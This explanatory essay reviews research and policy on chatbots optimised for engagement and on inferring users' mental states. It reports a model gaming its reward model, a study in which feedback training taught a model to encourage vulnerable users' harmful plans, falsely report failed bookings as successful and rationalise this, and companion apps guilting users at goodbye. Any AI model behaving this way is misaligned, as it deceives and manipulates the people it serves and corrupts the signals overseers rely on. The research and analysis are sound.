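Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. But depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model rather than replies that users liked, and it also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

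The team caught this drift because it measured engagement separately from the reward model's score. Engagement can drift from users' interests in the same way, and detecting that would require separately measuring whether people were better off. The published tests mainly measure engagement, safety, reply quality and how well characters keep to their descriptions.

Training for engagement also brought improvements that users would probably welcome. Unnecessary refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the model it was built from.

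### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first controlled demonstration that training on users' reactions can produce manipulation aimed at particular people. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. There were four kinds of conversation:

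- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
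- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, including extreme ones.

The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of vulnerable users who rewarded them. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. The result held when the descriptions didn't say the vulnerable users were gullible.

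A model can score higher by targeting its behaviour to different users. Suppose that 98 out of 100 users reward caution and 2 reward encouragement. A model that is cautious with everyone scores 98 points, and one that encourages everyone scores 2. To score 100, a model has to estimate which kind of user it is talking to and respond accordingly.

The obvious precautions worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, and it stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings. But the trained model then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the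 original. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers designed these scenarios so that harmful replies would earn the best ratings. The experiments therefore show what training can produce under those conditions, but not how often real users give such ratings. The researchers also call the advice chats unrealistic, and they rewarded approval rather than time spent. Still, the therapy result requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice, which is easy to believe.

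Later work has extended the finding to other rewards. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Small gains in performance consistently came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation or harmful rhetoric. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested real people in the United States, Britain and India, with experiments on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether people change their beliefs or decisions. This is sensible because a model can use these techniques without effect, or change people's minds with good arguments.

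### Replies to people who say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether companion apps try to make users stay when they say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two coders looked for tactics such as guilt, hints of something interesting to come, or ignoring the farewell. They found them in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

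The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as "real", but a program wrote the messages leading up to them and picked each goodbye from a prepared list. The apps' replies were real, and they came too early to have depended on a long relationship. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these replies came from training on engagement, from written instructions or from imitation of clingy characters in fiction. Business incentives might explain Flourish's lower rate, since it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, but one app is weak evidence.

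To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. A random choice determined the reply, and people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
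|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleading with the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply increased all the measures of continued use. The largest reported effect was up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the hint kept people for about 80 seconds more. That is little time in one evening, but it could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every day.

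People stayed because the hint made them more curious, or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations where people wrote again after a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave in 75.4% and responded politely in 42.8%. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". A count of messages alone would have recorded all of this as engagement.

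The participants hadn't chosen when to say goodbye and were being paid to take part, so some may have stayed to see what the researchers wanted. But these conditions were the same for the group with the neutral goodbye. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Market pressure would discourage some of these tactics, but probably not all of them. As the last column of the table shows, the grab and the plea made people much more likely to say they would quit. But the hint had the largest effect on use and no measurable effect on the intention to quit, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would probably keep using the hint.

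### Do heavy users become lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it compulsively, and they socialised less with other people.

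The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not its length, so these findings about time are correlations. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk more to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone who turned to the chatbot after a breakup in the second week would still count as a heavy user who became lonelier. The average participant became slightly less lonely over the month, but this is equally hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot.

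The random assignment shows that design affects use. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.35 minutes for those using text. Yet after adjustment for time spent, they were less lonely and less dependent than the text users, though this advantage faded among heavier users. The adjustment makes the comparison less reliable, because time spent was partly a result of the assignment. Even so, the results don't support the idea that whatever increases use must also increase dependence.

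A companion study of ordinary ChatGPT users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. It compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The heavy users' conversations contained more emotional content, such as requests for support, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

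Studies of companion apps have had mixed results. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they already had few friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Spending less time with others in person explained a small part of this association. Measuring people twice helps establish what came first, but it can't rule out an outside cause, such as an illness that lowers someone's well-being and keeps them at home with a chatbot.

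Trials that assign people to use a companion are more reassuring. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people used a chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session (average d = 0.20). Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because daily questions from researchers felt like attention, but on most days it was lower among people who had just used the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

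These trials tested moderate use that researchers had requested, not the hours of daily use that cause most concern. An average over 183 people could also hide serious harm to two or three of them. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers could ask a random half of a group of heavy chatbot users to cut down, then compare the two halves a month later.

### What companies measure and what they earn

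Most companies don't publish the measures they use to choose between versions of an assistant. OpenAI is the best-documented case, through its own statements and a New York Times investigation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in tests partly because users who had it were more likely to come back each day. Staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the updated model did too much to keep conversations going.

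OpenAI later released a model that agreed less readily and was better at recognising distress. But in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company could meet this goal by making the product more useful, and the article doesn't show that it used harmful methods.

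Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. That is a much smaller share than the 2% in the therapy experiment, but with 800 million weekly users at the time, it amounts to about 1.2 million people.

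OpenAI publicly rejects time spent as a goal. In August 2025, it wrote that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will want to keep subscribing, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promises that advertisements won't influence answers. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 statement rules out optimising for return visits, which OpenAI says it tracks.

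Subscriptions give a company reason to limit some kinds of use. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand, and each message uses computing power, so the company gains nothing directly from a longer conversation. But it gains if the subscriber renews, whether out of satisfaction, habit or attachment. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that retention goals and charging by use both favour easy, pleasant conversations over longer-term benefits that companies rarely measure.

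Advertising makes each extra conversation more valuable, because it is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, an $8-a-month plan, but not in more expensive plans. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year and had spread to more than 40 countries. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $20 billion, about 20 times that amount, so subscriptions and business customers still bring in far more.

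The share could grow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes OpenAI as under pressure to justify its $852 billion valuation. In most ChatGPT advertising campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for results such as sales, which rewards reaching people when they are making a decision more than keeping them engaged for hours. The system chooses advertisements using the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, earlier activity. A signal that someone is undecided about a purchase would be worth money in such a system even if it never changed the assistant's answer.

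### When a return visit is a good sign

A company can reasonably argue that people come back to things that help them. Someone who gets a clear explanation of card probabilities on Monday is likely to bring a question about dice on Thursday. Return visits also have an advantage over ratings because they show what people do with their own time. An assistant that wasted that time would eventually lose users to a rival. If vague answers drove people away, counting return visits would fix the problem with message counts.

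Whether it does depends on why people return. Suppose the two versions from before, which answer clearly 90% and 50% of the time, each bring back 60% of people the next day after a clear answer. If only 40% come back after a vague one, the clearer version has a return rate of 58% and the vaguer one 50%, so the company picks the right version. But if a vague answer leaves people with unfinished work and 70% of them come back to finish it, the clearer version's rate is 61% and the vaguer one's is 65%, so the company picks the wrong version.

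Other measures can help to separate these cases:

| What the company measures | If people return because the assistant helps | If a hook, habit or unfinished work brings them back |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people say a day later that they finished what they came to do | More visits, more finished tasks | More visits, no more finished tasks |
| Messages per finished task | Steady or falling | Rising |
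| Messages sent after the user has said goodbye | Few | Many |
| Whether people would choose to spend the same time again | Most would | Many would prefer to cut down |
| What happens when a random group gets no hooks or reminders to return | Visits hardly change | Visits fall, but finished tasks don't |

None of these works for every product. People don't use a companion to finish a task, for example, so the question about time spent is more useful there. For someone learning probability, a short problem to solve without help would be more informative than any of them.

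*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an attempt to build this kind of distinction into training. The method rewards a combination of longer-term outcomes, including signs of progress in therapy, so that retention alone doesn't earn a reward. The researchers also checked for signs of distress and would have stopped the experiment if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method could train a model purely for engagement.

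A better measure can also become less reliable once a company trains on it. If the reward depends on people saying they finished a task, a model can earn it by persuading them that they have, much as the booking assistant did. A company should therefore keep some measures out of training and the choice between versions, and use them only to check the result, as Meta's engineers did when they compared the reward model's score with real use.

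A company should also report results for vulnerable users separately. Suppose a new version raises the share of finished tasks by 2 percentage points for 98% of users but lowers it by 50 points for the 2% who are most dependent on the assistant. The overall figure still rises by about 1 point, and judging by that figure alone, the company would count the update as a success.

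## What are the privacy costs, and what do laws and developers' rules allow?

A company that wants to report results for its most dependent users must first identify them. Few people tell a chatbot that they depend on it, so the company would have to infer this from their messages and habits. The inference might help protect these users, but it would also create a record of something they never chose to reveal.

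### Telling an assistant and being read by it

Someone who types "I'm lost" has chosen to tell the assistant and has a fair idea of what it will do with the information. If the assistant instead infers confusion from a short reply after a long pause, the user hasn't chosen to share anything and probably doesn't know that the assistant has drawn a conclusion, so they can't correct it. The assistant may even infer something the user doesn't know. A 13-year-old using a mathematics tutor doesn't know whether they will go to college, but researchers could partly predict college attendance by running detectors on old tutoring logs.

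The information may also reach someone else. Suppose the card player's employer supplies the assistant, which infers that they struggle with percentages. This helps the assistant explain things, but if reported to a manager, it could lead the manager to deny them a promotion. A school could use a similar estimate to move a student to a lower mathematics class, and a lender could use it to advertise expensive loans to people who find interest rates confusing. Users might welcome the better explanations, but few would agree to these other uses. The principle at stake is what privacy scholars call contextual integrity, which holds that information should be used only in ways that fit the setting it came from.

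Asking for consent solves only part of the problem. People who let a company process their messages may not expect it to infer their moods, and a student can't easily refuse software a teacher has assigned.

### Discarding an estimate or keeping it

If an assistant discards its estimate of a user's confusion or engagement after replying, a mistake in the estimate affects only that reply. A company that keeps the transcript can still run a detector on it later, but someone would have to decide to do that. If the estimate itself is stored, anyone with access to the database can read it.

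A stored record can also reveal more than the individual estimates in it. The hypothetical detector catches 70% of confused moments and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If one student is confused 10% of the time and another 25%, it would raise about 31 alarms for the first and 36 for the second in a half-hour session with 90 checks, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 100 sessions, it would raise about 3,060 and 3,600, a difference far too large to be chance if the detector's errors are independent. The record would then show which student is confused more often, even though most of the alarms for both are false.

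A detector's inaccuracy therefore doesn't protect privacy once a company keeps the results. Some errors also don't average out, so a year's record of a student who habitually squints could contain thousands of entries with the same mistake.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

According to the law firm Wiggin, the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's preamble justifies it mainly on the grounds that the systems are unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring.

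The ban's wording doesn't specify how a system must infer emotions, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines include inferences from keystrokes as well as from faces and voices. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferences from written text among the practices the ban doesn't cover.

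For a tutor that a school uses with its students, the result depends on the signal:

| What the tutor does | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Infers frustration from a webcam | Yes | Facial expressions are biometric data |
| Infers anxiety from tone of voice | Yes | Voice patterns are biometric data |
| Infers stress from typing rhythm | Yes | The way a person types is a behavioural characteristic |
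| Infers frustration from the words typed | No | The content of a message isn't biometric data |
| Infers boredom from wrong answers and hint requests | Probably not | These describe the student's work, not their body or manner |

The distinction can be fine. If a student types "I give up", a tutor is allowed to infer frustration from the words but not from how hurriedly the student typed them. Many log-based detectors also use response times, which are harder to classify. A long pause before an answer is a fact about the student's work, but a detailed record of pauses and mouse movements looks more like a record of behavioural characteristics.

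Affective AutoTutor, which combined dialogue with a camera and a posture sensor, would have to drop the camera and the sensor before a European school could use it. The exceptions for medical and safety purposes wouldn't apply, because better teaching is neither. Under the guidelines, these exceptions are narrow, so an employer can't justify general monitoring of stress as concern for staff well-being.

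Whether the ban applies also depends on the setting. CMS gives the example of a call centre, which may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. The ban doesn't stop it from using voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, so software could lawfully analyse only the customer's side of a call. Similarly, a university may not use emotion recognition in admissions tests. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover an online language course that people take independently, but it does apply if a school requires its students to take the course.

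Systems outside the ban can still face other duties. The Act classes emotion recognition in general as high-risk, which brings requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The main amendments of 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with the first due to apply in December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. Those amendments were not about emotion inference itself.

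### Does confusion count as an emotion?

The Act's preamble gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, surprise and embarrassment, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban therefore doesn't cover a camera that checks whether a pilot is falling asleep. Confusion appears in neither group. It is a feeling about what a person knows, so a developer could argue that a confusion detector measures understanding instead of emotion.

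This argument would probably fail. The list of emotions is only illustrative, and the guidelines call for a broad reading of it. Under the guidelines, a school also may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, and confusion is at least as close to an ordinary emotion as attention is. A school that wants to avoid a fine should assume the ban covers confusion detected from a face or voice.

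Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that spotting a smile isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. By the same reasoning, software may note that a student's brow is furrowed but may not conclude that the student is confused. The guidelines also allow a school to use eye tracking during an online exam to check for unauthorised material. GazeTutor, which responded when learners looked away, is a less clear case, because the ban allows software to record gaze direction but the tutor treated looking away as a sign of lost attention.

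The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. The court could decide that the ban also covers text, since the ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

A chat tutor that falls outside the ban may still break other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act doesn't prohibit may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

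The GDPR covers conclusions about people as well as facts they provide. In the 2017 Nowak case, about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments are personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. The examiner's comments were therefore partly the candidate's data. An assistant's note that a user "gets lost when fractions appear" is a similar kind of assessment.

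The user can therefore ask to see the note, and the company needs a legal basis for making it. A company that infers confusion to improve an explanation can't simply reuse the estimate for an unrelated purpose, such as selling loans. But the right to move one's data to another service covers only data the user provided, so it generally excludes inferences.

Inferences are harder to correct than facts. A user can correct a wrong date of birth by showing a passport, but no document can prove that they weren't confused at a particular moment. The Nowak judgment links accuracy to the purpose of the data, and on that view a user could at least object that an old estimate no longer describes them. In practice, a short expiry date on these estimates would protect people better than a right to dispute each one.

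The GDPR places extra restrictions on the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these restrictions can apply to information that reveals such things only indirectly. Ordinary confusion about card probabilities isn't health data, but an estimate that a user is depressed almost certainly is, even if the user has only complained about being tired.

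### Laws that require companies to look for distress

Some companion chatbot laws, by contrast, require operators to watch for users in crisis. One is California's SB 243, in force since January 2026. The enacted text, California Legislature's *CA SB243*, requires operators to have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts, and to publish details of the protocol on their websites.

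The word "express" suggests that the duty applies only after the user discloses something. But the law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. A user who types "there's no point in going on" may be talking about a card problem or about their life, and a keyword filter can't distinguish the two. To comply, an operator has to infer the user's state of mind from the conversation.

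The law requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says these reports include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information about users. The law doesn't require operators to keep profiles of the people they refer.

SB 243 places extra duties on an operator that knows a user is a minor. The operator must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, during long sessions, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An operator that never tries to estimate age will know about fewer minors and so have fewer duties. This is good for the privacy of adults, who don't have to prove their age, but it gives careless operators an advantage over careful ones.

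An earlier version of California's *SB 243* would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law. It would have limited how companies use what they know about users, whereas the crisis protocol requires companies to learn more about them.

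New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind adults as well as minors that the companion isn't human.

China's rules cover a wider range of behaviour. In April 2026, five government departments issued interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and communication in ongoing emotional interactions with users. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses. The law firm Latham & Watkins says providers must submit a safety assessment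 before launching a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Although this rule was meant to protect users, providers couldn't have followed it without monitoring every user's emotional life. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a lively debate about the draft among Chinese AI specialists. The final measures replaced the draft, so its wording isn't evidence of what the law now requires.

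### What companies already detect

Companies infer some user states whether or not a law requires it. Since January 2026, OpenAI has predicted ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document, which means giving OpenAI or its contractor more personal data.

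In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that is the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes tighter restrictions on content about self-harm and eating disorders, and study support that guides students towards a solution instead of supplying it. How ChatGPT teaches therefore depends partly on an estimate of the user's age, even though age is weak evidence of whether someone wants to learn or just needs an answer.

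Elgan, a critic of the company, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for adults and chooses not to. That may be true of some features, such as the teen version's rule against suggesting it has feelings for the user. But many adults would object to restrictions designed for a 13-year-old, and applying them only to teenagers isn't in itself cynical.

Parents with linked accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. The alerts contain limited information, and parents can't read the conversations. But a correct alert still reveals something a teenager may have told nobody else, and a false one may start a painful conversation about a problem that doesn't exist. ChatGPT's break reminders, by contrast, only require tracking time.

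Outsiders can't judge the detection systems without error rates, which companies rarely publish. False alarms are probably a serious problem, because the signs these systems look for are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 at risk and also flag 9,985 others. Only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

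How much those 9,985 errors harm privacy depends mostly on who learns of them. If the assistant shows the user a hotline number and records nothing, each error causes a moment's annoyance. If it alerts a parent, or an employee who reads the conversation, thousands of people lose some privacy because of a mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company uses automated monitoring to look for violations of its policies and may, after human review, refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

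### What developers' own rules promise

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. One is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The revised document therefore encourages a form of user modelling but also limits it.

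A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories, earlier conversations and other context. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model shouldn't use information merely because it is available, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction from the user or anyone with more authority. The section also uses the term contextual integrity. For example, if a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, it shouldn't reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

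These rules fit confusion well. An assistant that once saw a user struggle with fractions shouldn't simplify every later answer, and if the user asks for the full derivation, it should give it. According to KIberblick, the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the new guidance as having the model work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but users who don't know that the assistant adapted an answer based on an assumption about them have no reason to ask about it.

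The Spec also addresses the risk that user modelling will produce flattery. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against optimising for immediate approval, and against the opposite mistake of deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

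OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) contains a narrower version of the promise not to optimise for time spent. It rules out optimising for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which leaves the company to decide which long conversations are beneficial.

Anthropic takes a similar position on engagement in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and to encourage reliance only where the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, unless they have said that they want to improve. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping them find other sources of it. Anthropic also wants Claude to adapt when there are signs that a user is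 a minor, but not to assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence.

Mowshowitz says that Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec emphasizes rules. Outsiders can more easily test whether a model follows rules. A researcher can ask ChatGPT whether it used a stored memory and compare its answer with the stored data, but it is harder to test whether Claude cares about someone in the right way.

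Both documents are limited as privacy protection because they describe how a model should behave in a conversation. OpenAI says the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory and monitoring. A model could follow every rule on context while a separate program scored the same transcript for signs of boredom. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. For stored estimates, a company's privacy policy and the law matter more than how the model behaves.

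### Forbidden at school, required at home

Laws that aim to protect users may forbid an AI system from inferring their state of mind or require it to do so. Suppose a 15-year-old becomes withdrawn and hopeless over a school year. In the EU, the school's AI mathematics tutor may not infer sadness from the student's face to adjust its lessons. In California, a companion chatbot the student uses must have a method for recognising suicidal thoughts in their messages.

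The EU's ban and California's law conflict partly because their purposes differ. The EU's ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and its lawmakers never objected to helping someone in danger. California's law concerns one kind of emergency, and the user gets a hotline number rather than a mark on a school record. A crisis also justifies an intrusion that a student's confusion about fractions does not.

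But a companion app could also use its crisis detector to decide when to plead with a user to stay, and neither SB 243's crisis protocol nor the EU's ban on emotion inference at work and school prevents this. A stronger rule would require operators to keep the results of crisis detection separate from advertising, ranking and training for engagement, and to delete those results once the user has received help.

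The EU's ban doesn't cover inferring confusion from text, the companion laws don't require it, and data-protection law permits it under conditions. A developer is therefore mostly free to build an assistant that notices when a user has misunderstood the second ace. The most private version would use its guess for the next reply and then discard it.

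## When should an assistant act on its guess, ask, or leave the user alone?

An assistant that suspects confusion can explain the point again, ask the user a question, or carry on as if it hadn't noticed. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much the help would benefit someone who needs it, and how much it would inconvenience someone who doesn't.

### Working out a threshold

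Let p be the probability that the user needs help, B the benefit of help they need, and C the cost of help they don't need. Leaving the user alone counts as 0. Then:

value of explaining = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when p > C / (B + C). If B is 2 and C is 1, the assistant should explain only when the chance that the user needs help is above one third.

Of the two hypothetical detectors described earlier, the weaker one was right in 32.3% of its alarms and the stronger one in 64.8%. Acting on the weaker detector's alarms just fails to pay, while acting on the stronger one's clearly does. Asking first changes the result. Suppose a question costs every user 0.5 but everyone answers truthfully, so that only people who need the explanation get it. Asking is then worth p × B − 0.5:

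| What the assistant does after an alarm | Alarms right 32% of the time | Alarms right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | 0 | 0 |
| Explains straight away | −0.03 | +0.94 |
| Asks first | +0.15 | +0.80 |

With these numbers, the assistant should leave the user alone when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 50%, and explain when it is higher. The classroom cameras' confusion alarms were right about 4% of the time, which is too low to justify even a question. If the penalty for asking were more than about 0.67, asking would never be the best choice.

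*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, because a vague but correct suggestion is easier to use than a precise but wrong one.

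A chat assistant can also shorten its help. Someone who asks "ok, so I just multiply them?" about the two aces may not need a new explanation, but the assistant can add that only 3 aces and 51 cards remain for the second draw. If reading this counts as a loss of 0.1 and it is still worth 2 to someone who needs it, the threshold falls to about 5%, so the assistant should include it whatever it guesses about the user's state of mind.

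### Confusion and the need for help

The calculation uses the probability that someone needs help, but a detector estimates the probability that they are confused. Some confused learners would work the problem out on their own and learn more that way. If half of them would, and 65% of the detector's alarms correctly identify confusion, only about 32% correctly identify a need for help, and the stronger detector is no better than the weaker one was.

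For a learner, C can include lost learning as well as annoyance, as D'Mello and colleagues found for knowledgeable users of Affective AutoTutor.

But waiting for people to ask for help has a drawback too, because a help button is a poor substitute for noticing a problem. Liu and colleagues cite research on online surveys in which often fewer than 10% of people used optional explanations of the questions. Many had already misread the question by the time help appeared.

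### What happens when models ask questions

Most research on clarifying questions concerns what the user wants, not what they have understood. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold calculation to questions about what the user wants. A language model lists the possibilities and estimates how likely each one is. It then generates possible answers to a question, predicts what it would do after each, and compares the average result with that of acting immediately. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Under this method, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, even if the answer would be informative.

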